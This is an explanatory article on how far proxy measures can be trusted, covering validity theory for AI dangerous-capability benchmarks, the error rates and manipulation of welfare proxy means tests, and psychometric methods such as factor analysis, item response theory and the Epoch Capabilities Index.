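# Proxy measures of AI capability and dangerous competence, and how far they can be trusted

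## What a proxy measure is and what makes one valid

A proxy measure is an observable quantity that people use in place of something they care about and cannot observe. Welfare offices, for example, use a proxy means test to estimate how poor a household is from its roofing and the size of the family. In artificial intelligence, the usual proxies are scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers), the amount of computation used to train a model, and results on tasks that resemble the real one. Developers and regulators use them to judge what a model can do, especially whether it could help somebody cause serious harm. Whether that judgement is sound depends on the reasoning that leads from the measurement to the conclusion. Psychologists, who face the same problem in measuring intelligence and personality, have studied this reasoning since the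 1950s under the name of validity.

### From a virology score to a claim of danger

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a test of virology, the Virology Capabilities Test, with a version in which the answerer must pick out every correct statement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the most capable models at about 52% on it and human experts at about 22%. Suppose a reader concludes that a model with such a score could help a novice make a pathogen, and so is dangerous. The conclusion may be right, but the reader has assumed a good deal besides the score:

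1. that the sampled questions stand in fairly for the wider subject;
2. that knowledge of the subject carries over into practical skill, such as working out why an experiment failed;
3. that the model's skill turns into success for the person it advises, who has to understand the advice and carry it out by hand;
4. that success in the laboratory leads to harm outside it.

The steps from knowledge to skill, and from the model's skill to a person's success, are the most doubted. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which defends such tests, concedes that a multiple-choice test on textbook biology gives no clear signal about whether a model can coach someone through the work in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for cases where a model improves an untrained person's practical skills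 enough for them to do a complex technical task competently, and treats gains in knowledge separately. Some evidence supports this distinction. *BioTIER* (2026) interprets the results of a laboratory trial with novices as a sign of a gap between benchmarked knowledge and laboratory capability.

Whether success leads to harm depends heavily on who the person is. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but are still limited by their lack of expertise, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders can bypass the checks that would stop anyone else.

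Someone who is 80% confident of each of the four assumptions, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident that all four hold (0.8 to the fourth power). In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of the steps in an inference to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can bring down the whole even if the other spans are sound.

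SecureBio values tests partly because a low score can rule danger out, since a model that clearly lacks certain knowledge probably poses no corresponding risk. This holds only if the harm requires that knowledge and the testers brought out what the model knew. It requires no assumptions about coaching or bench work, so a written test needs fewer assumptions to rule danger out than to establish it.

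### Capacity, tendency and reliability

What the reader wants to know about the model is a latent capacity, an ability that nobody can observe directly and that people have to infer from behaviour or other signs. The virology score is the proxy for it. A criterion is an outcome against which one can check a proxy, for instance the number of laboratory tasks that novices complete with the model's help. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, contrast the criterion, which one can measure directly, with the "construct", the psychologists' word for an attribute that one cannot: accuracy on linear algebra questions from a textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Dangerous competence is a latent capacity to cause severe harm or to help a person cause it. (Much of the literature has "dangerous capabilities" instead.)

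Dangerous competence concerns what a model can do and leaves aside what it is inclined to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat capacities and tendencies (they write "propensities") as mathematically different. More of a capacity never hurts: the probability of success on a task rises with it. With a tendency, both too little and too much can cause failure. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50%, and 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the even gamble is best; a reckless system takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the sure 10 dollars. They model the chance of success as a product of two S-shaped curves:

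$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the system does well, and $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at those limits. The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and $A$ scales the peak of the curve to 1. If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve equals 1 everywhere, leaving only the rising curve of an ordinary capacity.

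Evaluators have reason to measure both capability and propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the documents that suggest doing so. Evaluators also mix the two by accident. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave four models a long-form virology test ten times each and scored every refusal as 0, so a model that knew an answer but declined to give it got the same mark as one that didn't know it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it, and in these terms a refusal lowers performance without changing competence.

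People also confuse reliability with validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. If a model scores 52% on every run of a multiple-choice test, the score is very reliable, even if the model got it only by learning that the longest option is usually right. Poor reliability does limit validity, though. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.8 with success in the laboratory.

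### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capacity its users think it measures. Several kinds of evidence are used to judge it, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers.

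Tests of the same capacity should also agree with one another, a property called convergent validity. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) examines tests that ask what a pronoun refers to. In it, language models that had nearly solved one family of these tests did worse on certain pronouns from other datasets than systems trained only for that task, so the ranking depended on the choice of test. Discriminant validity requires that a score not track things it isn't meant to measure. Here the same work found that much of the reported progress vanished once the comparison held the underlying pretrained model constant.

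Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts an outcome observed separately. A virology test would have predictive validity if models that scored higher on it also gave novices more help in the lab. SecureBio urges researchers to make this comparison. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves a forecast based on other measures. For example, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capacity and tendency together predicted models' success better than either did alone.

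Items in a measure should be expected to agree only if they share a common cause. If knowledge of virology causes right answers to a hundred virology questions, the answers should rise and fall together across models, and removing ten questions should change little. Psychometricians call such indicators reflective. Formative indicators are instead the components that define an index. For example, an index of readiness to carry out an experiment might combine planning, troubleshooting and bench work. These components need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the index means.

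The builder of an index also has to choose how to combine its parts, and an average is a bad choice when the parts are steps in a chain. A novice who always succeeds at three of four steps and always fails at the other averages 75% but never completes the chain. That is a good reason to follow *ABC-Bench* (2026), which recommends that the tasks in biosecurity benchmarks correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise recommends separate measurements of information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

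### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what makes a measure valid, and the disagreement affects how much work a benchmark's developer must do. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three positions.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of predicted relations to other constructs and to observations. A measure is valid to the extent that its scores show those relations. On this view, a benchmark author has to draw up the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence make up broad capabilities such as reasoning. The benchmark author then builds a test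 for each task, combines the results into a weighted reasoning score, and checks across many models whether that score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If this pattern doesn't appear, either the tests or the theory may be at fault. The data alone are not enough to tell which, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

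Samuel Messick, and Kane after him, treated validity as a property of the inference from a score to a claim or decision, rather than of the test itself, and held that this inference has to be argued for. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where a measurement $M$ together with assumptions $A$ yields an inference $I$. A benchmark's developer states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. They apply this procedure to ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt the dataset, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version but kept their rank order. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore distrust the claim that an ImageNet error rate carries over to other images, but keep the weaker claim that models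 which rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher elsewhere too.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement that the capacity must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Showing this for a language model would probably mean finding the mechanism inside the network. Freiesleben thinks this isn't feasible for now, because research into such mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition.

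Freiesleben concludes that claims about capabilities need Cronbach and Meehl's network, because the causal account requires evidence that nobody has, and the argued inference deals with what follows from a score, which does little to clarify what "reasoning" or "theory of mind" means in a model. Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however strong. Freiesleben answers that a causal structure, if one exists, will produce visible correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. He also admits that a theory of human minds may fit language models badly.

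The case for treating validity as an argued inference is that one test can support some claims and not others, so a single verdict on the test is of little use. Cronbach and Meehl themselves wrote, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) simplifies the approach for policymakers, telling them to ask exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The two positions are less opposed than they look. Kane too held that inferences about theoretical attributes typically need a network to support them, and Freiesleben is an author on both sides.

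For dangerous competence, the argued inference seems the better place to start. Salaudeen and colleagues note that a test can be valid for predicting a measurable outcome even when nobody agrees on which construct it measures. If virology scores predict novices' laboratory results well, evaluators could use them for that purpose without a theory of virological ability. They need the construct when they cannot observe the outcome, as with a catastrophe, because they want to judge the risk before it happens.

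### What benchmark authors do in practice

Bean and colleagues checked how much of this work gets done. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark and coded each on 21 questions.

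| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Treats what it measures as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Marks answers by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
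| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts such as harmlessness. The 53.4% is generous because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The two comparisons at the bottom of the table are closer to what convergent and predictive validity require, and only about a third of the articles made either one. The 16.0% means most authors compared models without showing that the differences exceeded chance.

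These figures are approximate. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a gap of a few percentage points means little. The audit also leaves out tests published in specialist venues or released by companies without peer review. Many tests of dangerous competence come from those sources, and their record could be better or worse than that of the audited tests.

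### Errors at a cut-off

People turn a score into a decision by setting a cut-off and treating the models above it differently. A model that has the dangerous competence but scores below the cut-off is a missed case, and one that lacks the competence but scores above the cut-off is a false alarm. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed cases but adds false alarms. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the cut-off does not fit the consequences of misclassification.

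Evaluators can use those consequences to decide where to set the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a model with a given score is dangerous, $M$ the loss from a missed case and $F$ the loss from a false alarm. Restricting the model is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, that is, when $p > F/(F+M)$. If the loss from a missed case is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, evaluators should restrict the model once the probability exceeds 1%. SecureBio holds that the imbalance is very large in biology.

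Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes how the company activated protections designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and cited continued improvement in the relevant knowledge, which is evidence about the early part of the chain from score to harm.

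## How a welfare eligibility index estimates what it cannot observe

Where most people work informally, few have payslips or tax records, so a welfare office trying to identify poor households to pay cannot check the incomes people claim. The proxy means test, which began in Chile, instead predicts a household's living standard from things a visitor can see. In many countries, economists have checked these predictions against what households consume, so the test's errors are unusually well known.

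### From a survey to a score

The office begins with a national survey, often of 2,000 to 10,000 households, in which interviewers record what each household consumes. Analysts divide consumption by the number of people in the household, take the logarithm, and run a regression on visible traits:

$$\ln c_i = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $c_i$ is consumption per person in household $i$, the $x$'s are traits such as roofing, cooking fuel and family size, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the traits don't explain. Ordinary least squares, the usual method, picks the weights $\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, each weight corresponds to a percentage difference. If a metal roof has a weight of 0.2, a household with one has predicted consumption per person about 22% higher than an otherwise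 identical household without one.

Enumerators then visit households outside the survey and record the same traits. *Targeting the Poorest* (Kidd and Wylde, 2011), a critical study for the Australian government's aid agency, reports that interviews usually cover 10 to 30 traits and take about 20 minutes. The weights turn the answers into a score, which is the household's predicted log consumption, and households below a cut-off receive the benefit. The office can set the cut-off at the poverty line itself or choose one that admits a set share of the population, such as the lowest-scoring 20%.

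### Why the poorest look less poor than they are

R-squared is the share of the variation in log consumption that the traits account for. Let $y$ be a household's true log consumption, $\hat y$ its predicted value and $\mu$ the average. Least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions, so the variance of $\hat y$ is only $R^2$ times the variance of $y$. The predictions bunch towards the mean. If $y$ and $\hat y$ are jointly normal, the average prediction for households whose true value is $y$ is

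$$E[\hat y \mid y] = \mu + R^2\,(y-\mu)$$

With an R-squared of 0.5, households two standard deviations below the average get predictions that are, on average, only one standard deviation below it. Predictions for rich households are too low on average. A very poor household is usually poor partly because of something the formula can't detect from its roof and family size, such as an illness or a lost job.

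Households with the same score consume, on average, what the score predicts, so the formula is unbiased in that sense. But its predictions are biased for households that are truly poor, which are the ones the programme is meant to reach.

Suppose that log consumption follows a normal distribution, R-squared is 0.5 and 20% of households are poor. The poverty line is then 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation of the predictions is only $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ times as large, so the line is $0.84/0.71 = 1.19$ of their standard deviations below the mean, and only 11.7% of predictions fall below it. Poor households average 1.40 standard deviations of log consumption below the mean, but their predictions average only 0.70 below, which is above the poverty line.

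If the office instead takes the lowest-scoring 20%, it selects as many households as are poor, but some of those it selects are not poor. The score and the true value it estimates have a correlation of 0.71. The probability that two normal variables with that correlation both fall in their lowest fifth is 11.4%, so the office finds 57% of the poor households (11.4 out of 20) and misses 43%.

| Per 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor | Cut at the poverty line | Take the lowest-scoring 200 |
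|---|---|---|
| Declared poor | 117 | 200 |
| Poor and declared poor | 78 | 114 |
| False alarms | 39 | 86 |
| Missed cases | 122 | 86 |

In the right-hand column, the false alarms necessarily equal the missed cases, because each poor household left out frees a place for one that isn't poor.

### Error rates in Africa and Asia

The test performs worse on real data than in the example. In *A Poor Means Test?*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016) built a standard test from household surveys in nine African countries. R-squared averaged 0.53, close to the example's value, and ranged from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. With the poverty line set so that 20% of people were poor, the test classified only 8% as poor on average. It typically overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth by 50% to 100%. In Mali it classified only one household as poor, and that household was not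 actually poor. With normal distributions and the same R-squared, it would have classified nearly 10% as poor. The example assumes normal distributions, so it overstates the test's accuracy among the poorest, where accuracy matters most.

| Method, with 20% of people poor | Share of those selected who are not poor | Share of the poor who are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 80% | 0% |
| Standard test, cut at the poverty line | 48% | 81% |
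| Standard test, lowest-scoring 20% | 51% | 51% |
| Quantile regression, cut at the poverty line | 62% | 19% |

Compared with paying everyone, the standard test cuts the share of recipients who are not poor from 80% to 48%. With a higher poverty line that counts 40% of people as poor, it cuts that share from 60% to 31% but misses 36% of the poor. In the paper's assessment, roughly halving the share is a real achievement, but it came at the expense of the poor people left out.

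The quantile regression in the last row fits the weights to the 20th percentile of consumption among households with given traits, instead of the mean. It misses far fewer poor people, mainly because it classifies far more people as poor. It doesn't rank people any better. When Brown and colleagues made both methods select exactly 20% of people, both had an average error of 51%. More data didn't help much either, since nearly doubling the number of traits still left well over half of the poorest fifth misclassified when the cutoff was the poverty line.

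They also simulated how the errors affect poverty reduction. They gave each country a budget just large enough to end poverty if officials knew everyone's consumption, and paid an equal amount per person to everyone the test selected. Poverty fell from 20% to around 16%. No method they tried brought poverty below about three-quarters of its starting rate. Overall, the standard test did only slightly better than dividing the money equally among the whole population, and it did worse in a third of the countries.

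Kidd and Wylde found similar errors using survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. When they selected the lowest-scoring households, the errors were 44% to 55% for a programme covering 20% of the population and 57% to 71% for one covering 10%.

They also varied choices that have no correct answer, and found that overall error rates hardly moved even as some households gained eligibility and others lost it. For example, counting a child as half an adult changed the treatment of up to 16% of the target households in Bangladesh. Moving the weights to either end of their 95% confidence intervals changed the treatment of 7% to 11% of target households in the three countries they examined. An error rate can therefore be stable even when a particular household's eligibility depends on an analyst's arbitrary choice.

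### The case for the test

Defenders can say that the test does what governments adopted it to do, which is to limit payments to people who aren't poor. Such payments are a visible waste, and Margaret Grosh found in an influential 1994 comparison of Latin American programmes that this class of methods limited them best. Most of the households that the test wrongly selects are also not far above the cutoff. In Bangladesh, most of them were between the 20th and 40th percentiles of consumption, so they were still poor by the country's upper poverty line.

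Much of the remaining dispute is about the cut-off. Kidd and Wylde criticise the test but think it unfair to judge it by a fixed poverty line. A World Bank analysis for Pakistan reported that a test aimed at the poorest 10% would miss 88% of them, but under its fixed line the programme would have reached only 2.4% of the population. An office with money for 10% would have enrolled people in order of score until the money ran out, and would have missed fewer of the poor. Brown and colleagues reply that a government trying to reduce poverty against a fixed line should worry more about missing poor people than about including people who are not poor. In the nine countries they studied, the share of the poor who were missed was the better predictor of how much poverty remained after the payments, though nine countries are very few for such a comparison.

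Selecting a fixed share of households tests only how well the formula ranks them, which is all that an office with a fixed budget needs. Selecting households below a fixed line also tests whether the formula gets the *level* of consumption right, and for the poorest households it doesn't. The defence is therefore sound but limited, because error rates are still around half even when the formula only has to rank households.

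The other reply is that nobody has shown a better way to pick out the poor. Kidd and Wylde concede this for countries with large informal economies and weak administrations, although they prefer benefits for whole groups such as the elderly. The obvious rival is to ask the neighbours. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, compared the two in a randomised experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. A third of the villages used a proxy means test, a third held a meeting at which residents ranked every household from richest to poorest, and a third used the test only on households that the meeting had ranked low. J-PAL's *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives the result: the test misclassified 30% of households, and each of the other methods 33%. (These are shares of all households,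 rich and poor, so they are not comparable with the African figures.)

The test was slightly more accurate by the government's measure of poverty, consumption of less than two dollars a day. The neighbours were at least as good at identifying the very poorest. Their method also drew 60% fewer complaints, and Alatas and colleagues found no sign that local leaders steered the money to their relatives. The neighbours' rankings got worse as the meetings went on, probably because people got tired.

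### When the yardstick is wrong

The villagers made their extra "errors" because they were applying a different idea of poverty, one that gave weight to what a household could earn. For example, they ranked a widow's household as poorer than others with the same consumption. They were not ignorant of consumption, since their rankings contained information about it that the test's traits had missed. Their rankings also agreed better than the test's with people's ratings of their own poverty. Economists check the test against consumption, but consumption is itself a proxy for welfare, and part of the measured error is disagreement over what to measure.

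The consumption figures also contain mistakes. Respondents forget or understate what they consume, and their answers depend on how the questions are worded. In Cambodian surveys, measured consumption per person fell from 2,262 riels in 1993–94 to 1,799 in 1999, despite strong economic growth. Errors like these make the test look worse than it is. If a fifth of the variation in recorded consumption were random error, even an index that captured true consumption perfectly would have an R-squared of only 0.8.

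To see how much this mattered, Brown and colleagues took five countries where households had been surveyed more than once, and averaged each household's consumption across surveys so that random errors would partly cancel. With the cutoff at the 20% poverty line, the share of false alarms fell in four of the five countries. The share of the poor whom the test missed changed by less than six percentage points in every country, and rose in two. Errors in the consumption data therefore explain some of the false alarms but very little of the test's failure to identify the poor.

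### Weights that age

A formula reflects conditions in the year of its survey. Brown and colleagues found that a popular scorecard of this type, used in 59 countries, was released an average of 3.9 years after the survey, and offices began using it later still. In the five countries with repeated surveys, they estimated the weights from one survey and applied them to the next, one or two years later. With these older weights, on average 55% of those selected were not poor, compared with 48% in the main analysis. Payments left the poverty rate at about 19% instead of 17%, and simple payments to groups such as children and the elderly did as well or somewhat better.

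Household circumstances change, as well as the weights. Kidd and Wylde cite a study of Mexican cities in which only 7% of the households in extreme poverty in 2002 were still in that position in 2007. When a breadwinner falls ill, income drops at once, but the household still has the same roof and refrigerator. The test can likewise misclassify old people as better off because they keep possessions from their working years. Because most of the traits change slowly, the test is suited to finding long-term poverty but is a poor guide in a crisis.

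### Manipulation in Colombia

When a benefit depends on a score, people have a reason to change the score. Colombia's "Census of the Poor" gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the formula.

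Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. From 1998 onwards, the number of families drops sharply at exactly 47, the eligibility cut-off, with far fewer just above it than just below. They checked for causes other than manipulation. The roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers produce no such drop. Separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, show no drop either, so the 1999 recession is an unlikely cause.

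Most recorded scores matched what the formula gave for the recorded answers, which suggests that somebody falsified the answers rather than the scores. One municipality interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom fell below the cut-off. The gap at 47 was wider where mayoral elections were closer, which is consistent with politicians exchanging eligibility for votes. Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed, equivalent to a third of those who should have qualified.

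Colombia responded in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it prevents people from understanding or contesting a decision. When researchers in Nicaragua and Mexico asked why some families received payments and others didn't, some residents said it was a lottery or God's will. Another proposal is to change the traits regularly, but the traits that best predict consumption stay much the same from year to year, so dropping them makes the estimates less accurate.

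### What carries over to AI

Regression predictions of a dangerous competence would bunch toward the average in the same way. Suppose an evaluator predicted novices' success in the laboratory from a model's benchmark scores and training compute, with an R-squared of 0.5. A model whose actual help to novices was two standard deviations above average would, on average, be predicted to be only one standard deviation above. The predictions would therefore understate how exceptional the most dangerous models are, and a threshold set at a fixed level of real-world success would identify too few of them.

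Welfare offices can avoid part of this problem by ranking households and working down the list. Ranking doesn't suit dangerous competence, because the danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with other models. A rule restricting the top-scoring fifth of models would apply even if none were dangerous, and would miss some dangerous models if more than a fifth were. Raw benchmark scores don't bunch in this way because nobody has fitted them to an outcome, but for the same reason they don't estimate how much real help a model provides.

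The weights would also become outdated, probably faster than those for roofs and cooking fuel. Test scores might not relate to practical help in the same way from one generation of models to the next, and the newest model, usually the one being assessed, is never in the sample used to set the weights. Developers can also aim at a known test, as Colombian officials aimed at a score of 47. Camacho and Conover caught the officials because a gap in the distribution is easy to see with 18 million scores. A few dozen leading models would be too few to show such a pattern, so evaluators would have to look for manipulation in other ways.

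The larger difference is that a welfare office can check its proxy against consumption, which it can measure, imperfectly, in thousands of households. Brown and colleagues could count the missed cases in nine countries only because the surveys recorded what households consumed. AI evaluators seldom have equivalent data. A laboratory trial with novices comes close to measuring the outcome that matters, but it covers one model or a handful. An evaluator who sets a cut-off on a virology score therefore usually can't tell whether the cut-off misses a tenth of the dangerous models or four-fifths.

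## How a latent ability is estimated from test scores

Without an outcome to check scores against, AI evaluators infer abilities from the scores themselves, using two methods psychologists developed for human tests. Both methods estimate how much each language model has of whatever the tests have in common, based on how scores rise and fall together across models.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

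$$x = Lf + e$$

For one language model that takes $p$ tests, $x$ is the list of its $p$ scores and $f$ is the list of its values on a smaller number of factors. The error $e$ covers what is specific to each test, such as an odd answer format. The loadings in the table $L$ show how strongly each factor affects each test. Nobody observes $L$ or $f$, so an analyst must estimate them from the correlations between tests across many language models.

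With a single factor and scores in standard units, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. The squares of the loadings, 0.81 and 0.64, are the shares of each test's variance that the factor accounts for. Ten tests have 45 correlations between them but only ten loadings on one factor, so a single factor can easily fail to reproduce the correlations. If it does, the analyst adds another. Analysts often decide when to stop by using parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that account for more variance than factors from random data of the same size.

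An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. A confirmatory analysis is a stricter test of a theory because the researcher decides beforehand which tests each factor may affect.

### Item response theory

The factor equation is a straight line, but scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead, and usually works with single questions. In the two-parameter version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the probability of a right answer is

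$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the language model and $b$ is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a$, is the steepness of the curve, so when $a$ is high, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. For multiple-choice questions, analysts often add a third parameter for guessing, which keeps the curve from falling below 25% when there are four options.

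The analyst looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Because the ability estimates account for question difficulty, the analyst can compare models that answered different questions. Questions with low discrimination have little influence on the ability estimates, which is useful because Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

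### Saturation in numbers

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Item response theory measures this loss with a quantity called Fisher information, which for one question is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

The more information a set of questions carries, the more precise the estimate of ability. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For a question with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, the values are:

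| Ability θ | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.1% | 0.024 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.563 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 0.336 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 0.102 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.024 |

The question provides about one twenty-third as much information at $\theta = 3$ as at $\theta = 0$. With a hundred such questions, the standard error of the ability estimate would be 0.13 for a model at $\theta = 0$ and 0.64 for a model at $\theta = 3$. Measuring the second model as precisely as the first would take about 2,300 questions of the same kind, or a hundred with a difficulty of 3.

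The raw scores are just as uninformative at the top. A model that improves from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 1$ gains about 32 right answers in a hundred, but one that improves from 3 to 4 gains less than one, which a single error in the answer key could hide. The first row of the table shows the same loss of information on a test that is far too hard.

Hofmann and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing questions to suit the model. After each answer, they update their estimate of the model's ability and then ask the question that is most informative at that level. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this gave steadier and more valid results than a random selection of questions fifty times as large.

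### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) first fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, because few models are tested on every benchmark.

Overlaps in which models took which benchmarks make up for many of the missing scores. In a simple example, benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on A and never takes B, and a new one scores 50% on B and never takes A. A third model takes both and scores 73% on A and 27% on B. On the curve, these scores place the third model 10 points above the difficulty of A and 10 points below the difficulty of B. B is therefore 20 points harder than A, and the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one, although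 they have no test in common. The real calculation also has to estimate the slopes, and it estimates them together with the difficulties and capabilities.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets two values by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the organisation now fits the index by Bayesian methods, which give each model a range of plausible values, and reports the average with a 90% interval. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about training compute or release date. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark is still informative.

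Two benchmarks can be equally hard and still separate models very differently. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index value of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
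| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates that the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models would take about a year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on WeirdML.

A ten-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever on the scale it falls. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless in isolation, and that equal steps on the index need not correspond to equal steps in anything else people care about. A score of 150 is not a percentage or a level of danger, and it can change when Epoch adds data, even if the model's own results stay the same. Small gaps may also mean little. Among the leading models of spring 2025, Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and o3 at 147.1, but their 90% intervals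 overlap.

Ho and colleagues checked their estimates against the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that combining tests helps, though a time horizon is itself a test result, not a record of real-world work. The choice of index may not matter much for broad comparisons. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses Epoch's index to score how far the models evaluated in academic papers fall behind the frontier, and two of its results kept the same direction on two other scales.

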